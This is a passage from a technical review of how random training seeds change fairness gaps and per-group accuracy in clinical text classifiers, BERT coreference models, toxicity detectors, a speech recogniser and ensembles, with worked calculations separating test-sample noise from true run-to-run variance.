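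In the simple model above, a falling learning rate can remove the effect of data order. Suppose the first example moves the estimate all the way to its label, the second moves it half the way, the third a third of the way, and so on. The estimate is then always the average of the labels so far, so after a full epoch it doesn't depend on their order. With a constant rate of 1%, the estimate for a large group keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 7% of that of the labels. At a rate of 0.1%, the figure is about 2%.

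A neural network can reach many different solutions, so the order of early batches could still affect which one it reaches. In an experiment consistent with this, Summers and Dinneen kept all randomness fixed for part of training, then let one source vary. Starting the variation after 50 of 500 epochs produced almost as much spread in accuracy as varying it throughout, but later starts produced gradually less. If the last batches alone determined the result, even a very late start would have produced the full spread. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured overall accuracy rather than group accuracy.

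Using a low learning rate from the start is not a good test. When Ganesh and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0001 or increased the batch size to 1,024, the gap varied less, but the models had not finished learning after 300 epochs. Even after 1,000 epochs, their F1 scores were lower than with the standard settings. In his summary, Ganesh asks whether the effect would persist at the lower learning rates or larger batch sizes common for very large models.

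A better test would train at a learning rate of 0.001 until accuracy levels off, then lower the rate towards zero and compare the gap across data orders. If the reasoning above is right, the last-batch effect would be weaker, though the early data order could still matter. The final epochs would also be nearly identical, so using them in place of separate runs would seriously understate the spread.

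The source of randomness matters when interpreting studies whose seeds control only some of it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, three seeds changed the starting weights and dropout, but every run used the same data order because the seed was never passed to the shuffling code. The paper discloses this and treats its standard deviations as lower bounds. Fixing the data order may make little difference to the spread in overall accuracy, since one source of randomness can be enough to produce all of it, but it would remove nearly all of the variation in a fairness gap in a setting like the census experiments.

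## Fine-tuned language models and the test with equal group sizes

Most of the experiments so far left the test groups at their natural sizes, so test-sample noise could explain much of a small group's larger spread. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) tested this explanation in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on hospital notes with 1,000 pairs of seeds and found that results varied most for ethnic minorities. When they tested every group on the same number of patients, results for majority groups varied about as much as those for minorities.

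### Hospital notes and 1,000 pairs of seeds

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. In one task, a model used notes from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. In 25 others, it had to recognise a condition such as shock, pneumonia or chronic kidney disease. The training data had 11,384 examples for the mortality task and 22,033 for the conditions.

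Each classifier started from ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT already trained on medical text. ClinicalBERT turned the ten most recent passages of a patient's notes into lists of numbers, and a final layer used these to estimate a probability. In each pair of seeds, one set the starting weights and the other set the data order. For every pair, Amir and colleagues calculated the AUC for all patients, for men and women, and for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients.

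The paper calls the models fine-tuned, but it may have trained only the final layer and left ClinicalBERT itself fixed. Its learning rate of 0.01 is at least 200 times the rates used to fine-tune BERT in the MultiBERTs experiments described below. If only the final layer changed, the seeds affected less of the model, and fully fine-tuned models could vary more between seeds than these did.

Even so, some runs performed very poorly. For shock, the overall AUC ranged from roughly 0.4, which is worse than guessing, to 0.8, and the runs formed a good cluster and a poor one. Noise can't produce a range that wide in a test with 4,919 patients, so the runs themselves differed in quality, as Jordan found for BERT-large.

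To compare groups, the researchers subtracted the overall AUC from each group's AUC. This difference varied between seeds for every group, and most for minority groups. Choosing the seed with the best validation result did not remove this variation, because even among seeds whose validation AUC was within 0.01 of the best, the differences between groups varied widely on the test data.

### The spread that group size predicts

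Suppose the model is equally stable on all groups, the groups have equal shares of borderline cases, and all of the spread is test-sample noise. The spread of a group's AUC should then be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients from that group in the test. For mortality, the test included 1,860 White and 49 Asian patients, so group size alone would make the spread about six times as large for Asian patients (√(1,860/49) ≈ 6.2).

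The ratio is larger still for the measure that Amir and colleagues plotted. White patients made up 72% of the test set, so when their AUC changes, the overall AUC changes with it and the difference between the two stays small. For a simple average such as accuracy, the noise variance of this difference is

v × (1/n − 1/N)

where v is the average per-example variance and N is the size of the whole test set, here 2,591. The same rule should hold approximately for AUC if the groups' scores have similar distributions. The last two columns of the table give the predicted spread as a multiple of the spread for White patients. The expected deaths assume that each group had the overall death rate of 13%.

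| Group | Training patients | Test patients | Expected deaths in the test | Spread of AUC | Spread of AUC minus overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,044 | 1,860 | 242 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 1,081 | 226 | 29 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Hispanic | 353 | 84 | 11 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Asian | 251 | 49 | 6 | 6.2 | 11.5 |

A plot of these differences would therefore make the model's results look more than ten times as unstable for Asian patients as for White patients, even if the model were equally consistent for both groups. The Asian group also has only six deaths, so if one run ranks a patient who died above every survivor and another run ranks the same patient below every survivor, the group's AUC changes by a sixth, or about 17 points.

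### Cutting every group to the same size

Amir and colleagues then repeated the evaluation on part of the test data, with every group cut to the size of the smallest. In their example, shock, the smallest group was 95 Asian patients, so the White group shrank from 3,552 to 95. The results for White patients, men and women now varied about as much as those for minorities.

The test used the same models, which had learned from 15,652 White patients and only 485 Asian patients. If scarce training data made them much less stable on minorities, minority results should still have varied more.

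The researchers conclude that smaller samples explain the higher variance for minorities "in large part". They also report that a group's variance was inversely proportional to its size. Under Jordan's formula, exact inverse proportionality would mean the true variance was zero, but the researchers describe the pattern only in words and do not fit a curve to it.

The researchers also compared each seed's group differences on the validation data with those on the test data, which came from other patients. In most tasks, the correlation was very weak or absent, so a seed with small group differences on one set of patients was little or no more likely than others to have small differences on another. The researchers also tried choosing seeds by criteria that favored small group differences, but this brought no statistically significant improvement.

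### Could a real difference have gone unnoticed?

Shrinking the majority groups makes their accuracy noisier without reducing the noise in minority-group accuracy. If the added noise is large enough, it can hide a real difference in stability between the groups.

Suppose the true spread in the AUC for shock is 2 points for Asian patients and 0.5 points for White patients, a fourfold difference, and test-sample noise is 5 points in a group of 95. The measured spreads in the equal-size test would then be √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 points for Asian patients and √(5² + 0.5²) = 5.0 points for White patients, which would look the same on a plot.

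A thousand runs are enough to measure each of these spreads to within about 2%, but the choice of patients adds a larger error. About 7% of patients had shock, so a random sample of 95 would usually include two to eleven of them. If the White sample included six patients with shock instead of seven, its noise would rise by about 8%, which is more than the difference the test needs to detect.

The validation check has the same weakness. In this example, the Asian AUC on the validation data would correlate with the Asian AUC on the test data at only about 0.15, which many researchers would call very weak. Both results are therefore compatible with a fourfold difference in true stability.

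The difference doesn't show up in the full test set either. The measured spread would be 5.4 points for Asian patients and just under 1 point for White patients, a ratio of 5.6. Differences in group size alone would produce a ratio of 6.1, so a researcher who compared the two ratios would find no sign that the model was less stable on Asian patients. The true variance for White patients also raises their measured spread, which lowers the ratio.

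When the groups are the same size, there is therefore no evidence that these models were less stable on minorities. The test does not prove that they were equally stable, but it makes a very large difference unlikely. If the true spread for Asian patients had been 10 points, their measured spread would have been 11 points, more than twice that of the White sample.

### What a noise-corrected estimate would add

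A researcher could get a better answer from the same 1,000 runs by using the split-half method to estimate the true variance of each group's AUC, keeping all the patients instead of discarding most of the White patients.

In the example above, the true variance for Asian patients is 4 squared points. With 1,000 runs, the uncertainty from the limited number of runs would be about 1.3 squared points, so the estimate would probably be distinguishable from zero. With ten runs, it would be about 14 squared points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

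The runs in the poor cluster would need separate analysis. They learned almost nothing about shock and do badly on every group, so including them gives every group a large true variance. An estimate from all 1,000 runs would therefore mostly measure how often training fails, while one from the good cluster alone would show how much a usable model's AUC for each group depends on the seed.

More runs cannot make up for having only seven Asian patients with shock. The estimate would be right on average over all the patients the hospital might have treated, but those seven could be unusual. Combining the 25 conditions would help somewhat, although many patients appear in several of them.

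### Fairness audits with a single seed

Noise can make an audit misleading even if the model is stable. Amir and colleagues used 100 seeds to repeat about half of Haoran Zhang and colleagues' 2020 audit of clinical language models. For each pair of groups, the audit reported the number of tasks with a statistically significant gap and the share of those gaps that favoured one group.

Some results hardly depended on the seed. On average, recall differed significantly between Medicare patients and others in 15 tasks, and 93.8% of these gaps favoured Medicare patients, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points across seeds. The results for Black patients varied more. On average, their recall differed significantly from that of other patients in only 3.8 tasks, and 37.9% of these gaps favoured Black patients, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points. With about four significant tasks, reversing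 the gap in one task moves the percentage by about 25 points. An audit with one seed could easily have reported that most of the gaps favoured Black patients, or that none did.

### Gender bias in 25 BERT models

Models like ClinicalBERT first learn from large amounts of general or specialist text, a stage called pre-training. Amir and colleagues varied only the training after this stage. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated pre-training 25 times with different starting weights and data orders.

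A case study of gender bias used each of the 25 models to train five systems for coreference resolution, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. The test had 720 sentences about 60 occupations, with male, female or neutral pronouns. The bias score was the correlation between how strongly a system linked each occupation to one gender and the occupation's gender balance in US labour statistics.

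Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% with a variation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Jordan's shortcut predicts about 1.6 points of noise for 720 independent sentences at this error rate, so noise alone could explain the variation in accuracy.

Much of the variation in bias came from pre-training. When Sellam and colleagues averaged the bias of the five systems built on each model, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 if pre-training had made no difference. Based on the difference in variances, pre-training accounts for about four fifths of the variation between averages. This alone doesn't establish true variance, because every system was tested on the same 60 occupations, and a model could be unusually biased on those but not on others.

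The researchers trained 25 systems on each of five models and compared two of the models with the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that resamples both the runs and the test examples. The two models' bias correlations, 0.368 and 0.571, differed significantly (p = 0.009). This is evidence of a real difference, but weaker than a p-value of 0.009 would normally be, because the researchers tested the model that had stood out on a plot. Five models form ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.09.

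Another comparison, between two ways of reducing bias by swapping pronouns in the pre-training text, shows why it matters to resample both runs and occupations. The difference between the two methods had a p-value of 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, reach a different view of similar variation. They studied 50 pre-training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes, and gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds. They suggest that small or poorly written tests caused this, rather than actual differences in bias, but they did not separate the two statistically.

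Neither study reports the spread in accuracy for each group. The bias correlation is a single number for all occupations, so it cannot show whether accuracy varied more on sentences about women than on sentences about men. The coreference test would suit that comparison because its sentences differ only in the pronoun, and the comparison is possible because Sellam and colleagues released all 25 models.

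Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models with different pre-training seeds disagreed 9.9% of the time on ordinary test sentences and 18.1% of the time on sentences designed so that common shortcuts fail. Accuracy on the latter varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training seed. This fits Jordan's finding that true variance is larger when test data differ in kind from the training data, but these sentences do not represent a demographic group.

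### Toxic comments and who they mention

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models to recognise toxic text, using eleven seeds for each. They grouped comments by topic, such as whether they mention religion, because the data did not identify who wrote the comments. Their fairness gap, equalized odds, is the larger of the differences between the two groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

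The gap varied much more between seeds than accuracy did. On Jigsaw, a large collection of comments on news articles, it varied by up to 5 points. On HateXplain, a smaller collection of social media posts, the gap for religion varied by 15 points or more for several models. One of them, DeBERTa-large, had a gap of 11 points with one seed and 30 with another, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless text) stayed between 79% and 80%.

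The small number of toxic comments that mention religion could explain the Jigsaw result. The test set had 3,316 comments that mention religion. If 8% of them were toxic, as in the whole collection, the true positive rate for this group would depend on about 265 comments. If two runs classified a fifth of those differently, noise alone would typically produce a range of about 6 points over eleven seeds.

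HateXplain's test set had only 468 posts that mention religion. If 100 of them were harmless and two runs again disagreed on a fifth of those, noise would typically produce a range of about 11 points in the false positive rate. One model in fourteen might reach 15 points by chance, but Baldini and colleagues found several that did. Some of this variation is probably real, unless far fewer than 100 of the posts were harmless. HateXplain's smaller training set may be one reason, since it had about 15,000 posts compared with Jigsaw's 1.4 million comments.

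These results are also only for gaps, so they do not show which group's error rate changed.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) come closer to a comparison by group in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned one toxicity model 40 times and kept the 35 runs that performed about as well as a published model. On average, two runs disagreed on 8.3% of texts. At least one run disagreed with the others on 34% of texts, and that share was 35% for texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for texts attacking women or men. In a second set of 16 runs, trained on the Jigsaw data, the share was more than twice as high for racist texts as for texts attacking women or men.

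As with the changed predictions in the census experiments, a small test group does not inflate these shares, but the differences between groups could be due to how hard the texts are to classify rather than to scarce training data. Predictions differed between runs more often for texts on which human annotators had disagreed, and some groups may be the target of more ambiguous insults. Gomez and colleagues did not report the spread in accuracy for each group.

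### Few studies of current language models

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 retrain a current language model with several seeds and report the results by group. The clearest example, by Ginjala and colleagues, is about speech, and the next section covers it. Studies of text models have measured other things.

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with three seeds on each of two datasets and measured how much fine-tuning shifted bias in the model's internal representations. The average shift over 24 social groups had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.013 for one dataset and 0.024 for the other. If the groups varied independently and equally, the 0.024 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.12 for each group.

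*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also used three seeds, but it examined cognitive biases in models' answers. It notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tests and found a variance of 18.22 on one of them, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. It does not break that result down by demographic group.

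Recent audits of medical chatbots often measure randomness in a model's responses rather than in its training. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of cases when researchers repeated the same prompt. That rate is a useful baseline for judging whether changing a patient's race affects the answer. But the model's weights were the same each time, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of retraining.

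Larger models can still depend heavily on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds. This was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method it tested. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the model, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures are for a whole test set, and a comparison between small demographic groups would usually need more seeds.

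## Speech recognition across six training seeds

The clearest evidence that retraining can change a model's accuracy on a demographic group comes from speech recognition. In September 2026, Ginjala and colleagues retrained part of a speech recogniser with six seeds and measured its errors by ethnicity, accent, gender and age. The error rate for Black speakers, the ethnic group with the highest error rate, varied across seeds much more than the limited number of test recordings can explain. But Black speakers were the largest ethnic group in the test, so the result is only weak evidence about small groups.

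### What the seeds could change

The recogniser, Granite-Speech-2B, is an IBM system built around a language model with two billion parameters. As Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Granite-speech*, an encoder turns each second of a recording into 50 lists of numbers. A projector then condenses every 15 lists into three, so the language model receives ten per second of audio, from which it writes the transcript. The language model's original weights stay fixed, and small sets of extra weights called LoRA adapters adjust it to speech.

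Ginjala and colleagues kept the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the projector and the adapters, using 460 hours of audiobook readings from LibriSpeech. They used six seeds and five levels of audio compression, where the level is the number of the encoder's lists that the projector condenses into one. All runs started with identical weights, so a seed could change only the other random choices, such as data order and dropout. They tested the models on Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, and Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands.

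Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues included compression because of their earlier paper, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), which compared nine released recognisers and concluded that compression predicted accent fairness better than language model size did. In three models of roughly similar size, the highest error rate for any accent was 1.82 times the lowest with low compression, 2.00 times with medium and 3.30 times with high. However, these models also differed in their encoders, language models and training data, and each came from a single training run. The new experiment changed only the compression and the seed.

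### The error rate for Black speakers

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a dataset of voice commands that 593 paid participants in the United States recorded on their phones. The table gives the size of each ethnic group and the word error rate of Granite-Speech-2B, as IBM released it, from the earlier benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues.

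| Ethnic group | Speakers | Recordings | Word error rate, released model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 180 | 7,807 | 13.4 |
| White | 124 | 5,646 | 10.0 |
| Native American | 105 | 4,632 | 6.2 |
| Asian | 82 | 3,854 | 5.3 |
| Hispanic | 63 | 2,814 | 5.6 |
| Pacific Islander | 22 | 969 | 5.4 |
| Middle Eastern | 17 | 749 | 6.3 |

In the retraining experiment, the error rate for Black speakers ranged over 4.68 points across the six seeds, and its 95% bootstrap interval was 1.76 points wide. These widths are not directly comparable, because the range of six runs typically spans about 2.5 standard deviations and a 95% interval spans nearly four. The implied standard deviations are about 1.85 points for seeds and 0.45 points for recordings, so changing the seed moved the error rate about four times as much as sampling other recordings would have.

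The bootstrap interval may be too narrow. In their earlier benchmark, Ginjala and colleagues resampled individual recordings, but each Black speaker in Fair-Speech contributed about 43 of them. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore recommend averaging each speaker's errors first. They use 15 points as a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation in error rate between speakers. With 180 speakers, the 95% interval would then be about 4.4 points wide, almost as wide as the range across seeds.

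This doesn't undermine the finding, because most of that interval comes from lasting differences between speakers, which don't add to the variation between runs. For test-sample noise alone to produce a standard deviation of 1.85 points, each speaker's error rate would have to vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of about 25 points (1.85 × √180), which is more than the typical difference between speakers. If each speaker's standard deviation were 8 points, noise would contribute only 0.6 points, and the true standard deviation between runs would still be about 1.75 points.

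Another possible cause is a few very bad transcripts. Word error rate has no upper limit, since a recogniser that gets stuck repeating a phrase can add dozens of words that nobody spoke. A few such failures in one run could raise a group's error rate by several points. They would also widen the bootstrap interval, because some resamples would include more of them than others. Something like this may have affected White speakers in the earlier benchmark, where the released model inserted more words for them than for Black speakers, and their interval was 3.1 points wide, compared with 1.6 for Black speakers. The narrow interval for Black speakers in the new experiment suggests that rare failures were not the main cause there, provided that it was also narrow in the runs with the most errors.

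### Worst-served, but not smallest

The variation for Black speakers therefore probably comes almost entirely from real differences between training runs. This does not establish whether the model is less stable on Black speakers than on others, or whether scarce training data is the reason.

Based on group size in the test, we would expect the opposite pattern. If speakers in every group were equally changeable, test-sample noise would be about three times as large for the 17 Middle Eastern speakers as for the 180 Black speakers. Group size in the training data is unknown. Herron and colleagues list LibriSpeech among the datasets with too little demographic information for studies of bias. Few of its speakers may be Black, but we can't relate a group's stability to its share of the recordings without knowing that share.

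If retraining changed every group's error rate by the same proportion, the group with the highest error rate would still have the largest range in points. If the retrained models made about as many errors as the released one, the 4.68-point range for Black speakers would be about 35% of their error rate. The same proportion would be about 3.5 points for White speakers and 1.9 for Asian speakers.

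Even if each group's error rate were known for every run, six runs would allow only a rough comparison. If the groups' results are treated as independent, one group's spread across runs would have to be about 2.7 times another's for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

The ethnicity gap gives some indirect evidence. Ginjala and colleagues measured the difference between groups relative to the level of error. This normalised gap would stay the same if retraining changed every group's error rate by the same proportion, but it varied considerably between seeds, so some groups' rates must have changed proportionally more than others. These were not necessarily the rates for Black speakers. In the released model, Asian, Pacific Islander and Hispanic speakers had almost equal error rates at the lower end, so the group with the lowest rate could easily change from run to run. One of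 those groups has only 22 speakers.

### Enlarging the accent test

The accent test was better suited to checking for test-sample noise because some of its groups were very small. The original 2,333 Common Voice recordings included 1,193 with a US accent, 99 with a Canadian accent and 51 with an African accent. Ginjala and colleagues replaced this test with one of 8,998 recordings, divided almost equally among the six accent groups.

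The bootstrap interval for the accent gap became nine times narrower. Nearly quadrupling the total number of recordings would normally only halve the width, but the gap compares the highest and lowest error rates, so its precision depends on the data from those two groups. One of them, the African group, had grown nearly thirtyfold.

The variation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219, but it should also have fallen sharply if it had been mostly test-sample noise. The variance, which is the square of these figures, fell by about 8%, so noise had probably contributed little more than that to the original result.

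This tests the noise explanation directly, because the researchers changed the size of the test groups without changing what the models had learned. One possible weakness is that volunteers can record many sentences for Common Voice. If 1,500 recordings came from a few dozen people, they would reduce the noise less than the bootstrap suggests. Herron and colleagues point out that extra recordings from the same speaker improve the precision of a group's average only up to a point.

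Fair-Speech has 180 Black speakers, so a few unusual voices cannot easily explain the result there. In the accent test, the variation persists even though every group has the same number of recordings.

### Seed against compression

To compare the seed with compression, Ginjala and colleagues took a balanced set of nine runs, with three seeds at each of three compression levels. They then divided the variance in the normalised ethnicity gap on Fair-Speech into three parts:

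total variation = differences between seed averages + differences between compression averages + remainder

The seed accounted for 85.3% (p = 0.009) and compression for 8.3%, which leaves 6.4%.

The 85.3% figure is the share of variation explained by differences between the seeds' average gaps, not all the variation due to randomness. Each average covers all three compression levels, so the share is large only if a seed produces a similar gap at each level. If the nine runs had been unrelated random draws, the seed and compression would each have accounted for about a quarter of the variation on average, and the remainder for half. A seed that produced a large gap at one compression level therefore tended to produce a large gap at the others.

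Data order could explain this, as it did in the census experiments, if a given seed produces the same order of recordings at every compression level.

The percentages depend on which seeds and compression levels the researchers compared. Three seeds that happened to give similar results would have made the seed look less important, and more extreme compression would probably have increased compression's share. The result also doesn't hold for gender or age, where compression explained more of the variation than the seed did.

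These groups overlap, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Veliche and colleagues found that Black men made many more of the recordings than Black women. When Herron and colleagues compared people who were alike in other respects, the differences by gender and age largely disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. A change in the gender gap may therefore partly reflect a change in the ethnicity gap, or the reverse. Compression may also affect features of speech that differ with age and sex, such as pitch and speed, but the variance shares cannot show whether it does.

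### Accuracy, dropout and more training data

The six runs performed almost identically on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, so none had failed to learn the task. On Common Voice they differed a great deal, and the accent ratio (the highest error rate for any accent divided by the lowest) had a correlation of 0.94 with overall error.

Ginjala and colleagues report that the seed's effect persists after they control for accuracy. For accent, however, most of the instability in the gap is closely tied to instability in overall accuracy. The ratio has a correlation of 0.94 with overall error, which leaves about 12% of the ratio's variance, or about a third of its standard deviation, unexplained.

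If the ratio increases with overall error, the worst-served accent's error rate grows by a larger factor than the best-served accent's. For example, error rates of 10% for one accent and 4% for another give a ratio of 2.5. A bad run that doubled both rates would leave the ratio at 2.5, but one that raised them to 25% and 6% would increase it to 4.2. Some of the correlation is automatic, because errors on the worst-served accent also count towards the overall figure. Even so, a bad run seems to affect speakers with that accent disproportionately.

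Dropout was another possible cause, but 78% of the variation between seeds remained when the researchers trained without it. The 22% reduction does not isolate dropout's effect, because the effects of different sources overlap, and dropout might produce considerable variation on its own. Since these runs had identical starting weights and no dropout, data order is the most likely cause of the remaining variation, though implementation noise may have contributed.

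The most important limit on the finding appeared when Ginjala and colleagues trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a larger and more varied set than the 460 hours used before. The seed caused more variation than compression did in 23 of 30 fairness measures with 460 hours, but in only six with 960 hours. All 30 measures came from the same models and many of the same speakers, so they are not 30 separate tests. The drop is still large, and the researchers conclude that the larger training set weakened the effect of the seed without removing it.

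One would expect this if instability came from gaps in the training data, but the comparison cannot show which gaps matter because the larger set added speakers, hours and difficult speech all at once, instead of changing only one group's share.

### Audiobooks and voice commands

The test speech also differed from the training speech for every group. The training set, LibriSpeech, consists of books read aloud. The test set, Fair-Speech, consists of commands, such as a request to play a song. Veliche and colleagues say that participants chose their own words in response to broad prompts, but the earlier benchmark paper says they read the same sentences, which would have ruled out differences in vocabulary between groups. True run-to-run variance is often much larger when the test data differ from the training data in this way, as Jordan found with photographs and drawings.

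In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser for Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalaya, with five seeds on only 8.8 hours of speech and tested it on recordings from the same collection. The word error rate was high, averaging 47.0%, but it varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points and a range of about 1.6 points. In the experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, the range on Common Voice was 8.57 points, more than five times as large, although the models had over 50 times as much training data. The two studies used different recognisers, so the comparison is loose, but a shortage of data alone does not seem to produce such large differences between seeds. Batra and colleagues did not report results by speaker group.

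The recogniser's earlier training further complicates the comparison. According to Saon and colleagues, the released Granite model was trained on roughly 60,000 hours of speech, including 2,600 hours of Common Voice and all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so the encoder had already learned from Common Voice before the experiment began. If the projector and adapters also started from their released weights, training them on audiobooks alone could have made them worse at other kinds of speech, by an amount that depended on the seed. The experiment would then mostly measure how unstable a model becomes when a developer adapts it to a narrow collection. Developers often do this, but the results may not apply to a recogniser trained on all 60,000 hours.

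### When two single runs really differ

Ginjala and colleagues used their results to derive a rule for comparing two systems, each trained only once. The difference between two independent runs has √2 times the standard deviation of a single run. If the results follow a bell curve, two runs of the same system will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 single-run standard deviations 95% of the time. A larger difference is unlikely to be due to the seed alone.

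The threshold for the normalised ethnicity gap on Fair-Speech is 0.30, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that standard deviation came from six runs, the correct threshold could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.74. The rule also assumes that both systems vary as much as the one in the experiment, but a model trained on more varied speech may vary less.

The rule can be applied to the released recognisers. In the earlier benchmark, Ginjala and colleagues described the larger Granite model, with eight billion parameters, as having the smallest ethnicity gap of any competitive model. A rough equivalent of the normalised gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. This is 0.84 for that model and 0.90 for Granite-Speech-2B, and the difference of 0.06 is far below the threshold. Qwen3-1.7B, which compresses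 audio much less, has a gap of 1.20 on the same measure. That is 0.29 more than Granite-Speech-2B, so even the contrast between low and high compression would fall just below the threshold.

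## What disagreement between retrained models and ensembling reveal about groups

Few studies report each group's accuracy in every run. Many more combine several runs into an ensemble or count how often runs disagree about the same person, which gives indirect evidence about groups. If averaging the runs' predictions helps one group much more than another, the first group's errors probably changed more from run to run. But this inference can be wrong, and it is about predictions for individual people rather than the group's accuracy.

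### Errors that averaging removes

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a very large ensemble outputs the majority answer from its runs. The table shows how ensembling affects predictions for one person.

| Runs that are wrong about the person | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy of the ensemble | Change (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | +10 | 18% |
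| 40% | 60% | 100% | +40 | 48% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | −40 | 48% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | −10 | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Averaging corrects errors that fewer than half the runs make, but it also overrides the correct runs when more than half are wrong. A group with many people in the second and third rows will gain a lot of accuracy. But if half of a group is in the third row and half in the fourth, the gains and losses cancel, even though two runs disagree about nearly half its members. A group on which every run is wrong also gains nothing, like the very small groups that the lender in the regression example almost always refused. A small gain is therefore weak evidence of stability and no evidence that a model treats a group well.

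A large gain does not show that a group's accuracy is unstable either. Suppose each person in a group is misclassified by a fifth of runs, so the average run is 80% accurate and a large ensemble is 100% accurate. If errors on different people are independent, every run's accuracy on the whole population is very close to 80%, and the true run-to-run variance is close to zero. If instead one run in five gets the entire group wrong and the others get everyone right, the true standard deviation is 40 points. The ensemble gains 20 points in both cases because its answer for each person depends only on how many runs are wrong about that person. Gains from averaging are therefore related to Jordan's per-example variance, but they don't measure the covariance between people's errors that makes up the true variance.

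A small test group inflates the run-to-run spread. It makes the estimated gain from ensembling less precise but not larger on average, which is one advantage of using ensembling as a probe.

Real ensembles are also finite, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that small ensembles can still make different predictions. If 40% of runs are wrong about someone, a vote among five runs is wrong 32% of the time. Two such ensembles disagree about that person 43% of the time, only slightly less than the 48% for two single runs. Two ensembles of 21 runs still disagree 29% of the time.

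### Gains for the worst image classes

*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) built ensembles of 20 image classifiers that differed only in training randomness. It compared each ensemble with a single base model on the ten classes where that model was least accurate and the ten where it was most accurate. On CIFAR-100, ensembling raised accuracy on the worst classes by 14% to 29% of the base model's accuracy, depending on the architecture, and on the best classes by 1% to 4%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the largest gains were 55% on the worst classes and 5% on the best.

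Overall accuracy levelled off once the ensemble had four or five models, but accuracy on the worst classes was still improving at 20. We would expect this if those classes contain more borderline cases. When 10% of runs are wrong about an image, a majority vote among five runs is right 99% of the time, but when 40% are wrong, even a vote among 21 is right only 83% of the time.

Ko and colleagues attribute the uneven gains from ensembling to disagreement between retrained models, or churn. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, churn was 39.9% in the worst classes and 7.8% in the best. Across architectures, churn correlated with the gain from ensembling at 0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet. Ko and colleagues conclude that averaging can overcome the poor results on the worst classes because those results do not come from a systematic failure.

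That conclusion is too strong, because averaging did not correct most of the errors in the worst classes. The ensemble of ResNet-18 networks was still wrong on 41% of images in the worst CIFAR-100 classes and on 75% in the worst TinyImageNet classes.

Measuring gains relative to starting accuracy also affects the comparison. A rise from 50% to 55% is a relative gain of 10%, but a class that starts at 92% cannot gain more than 9% even if the ensemble is perfect. An alternative is to use the reported accuracies to calculate the share of errors removed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 59.1% on the worst classes and from 92.0% to 94.2% on the best, so the ensemble removed 19% of the errors on the worst classes and 27% of those on the best. In nine of the twelve combinations of architecture and image dataset, the ensemble removed a larger share of errors on the best classes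 than on the worst. The worst classes gained more points mainly because they had more errors to remove.

Churn has a similar relationship to error. Under the calibration condition behind Jordan's shortcut, two runs disagree exactly as often as a single run is wrong. ResNet-18 came close to this in its best classes, with 8.0% error and 7.8% churn, but in its worst classes it had 50.3% error and only 39.9% churn. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) describe the same link between error and disagreement in medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. Runs disagreed on 1.2% of cases for one blood-cell classifier and on 50% for one breast-ultrasound classifier. They also found images that every run misclassified, and neither disagreement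 nor ensembling can reveal those errors.

### How much is regression to the mean?

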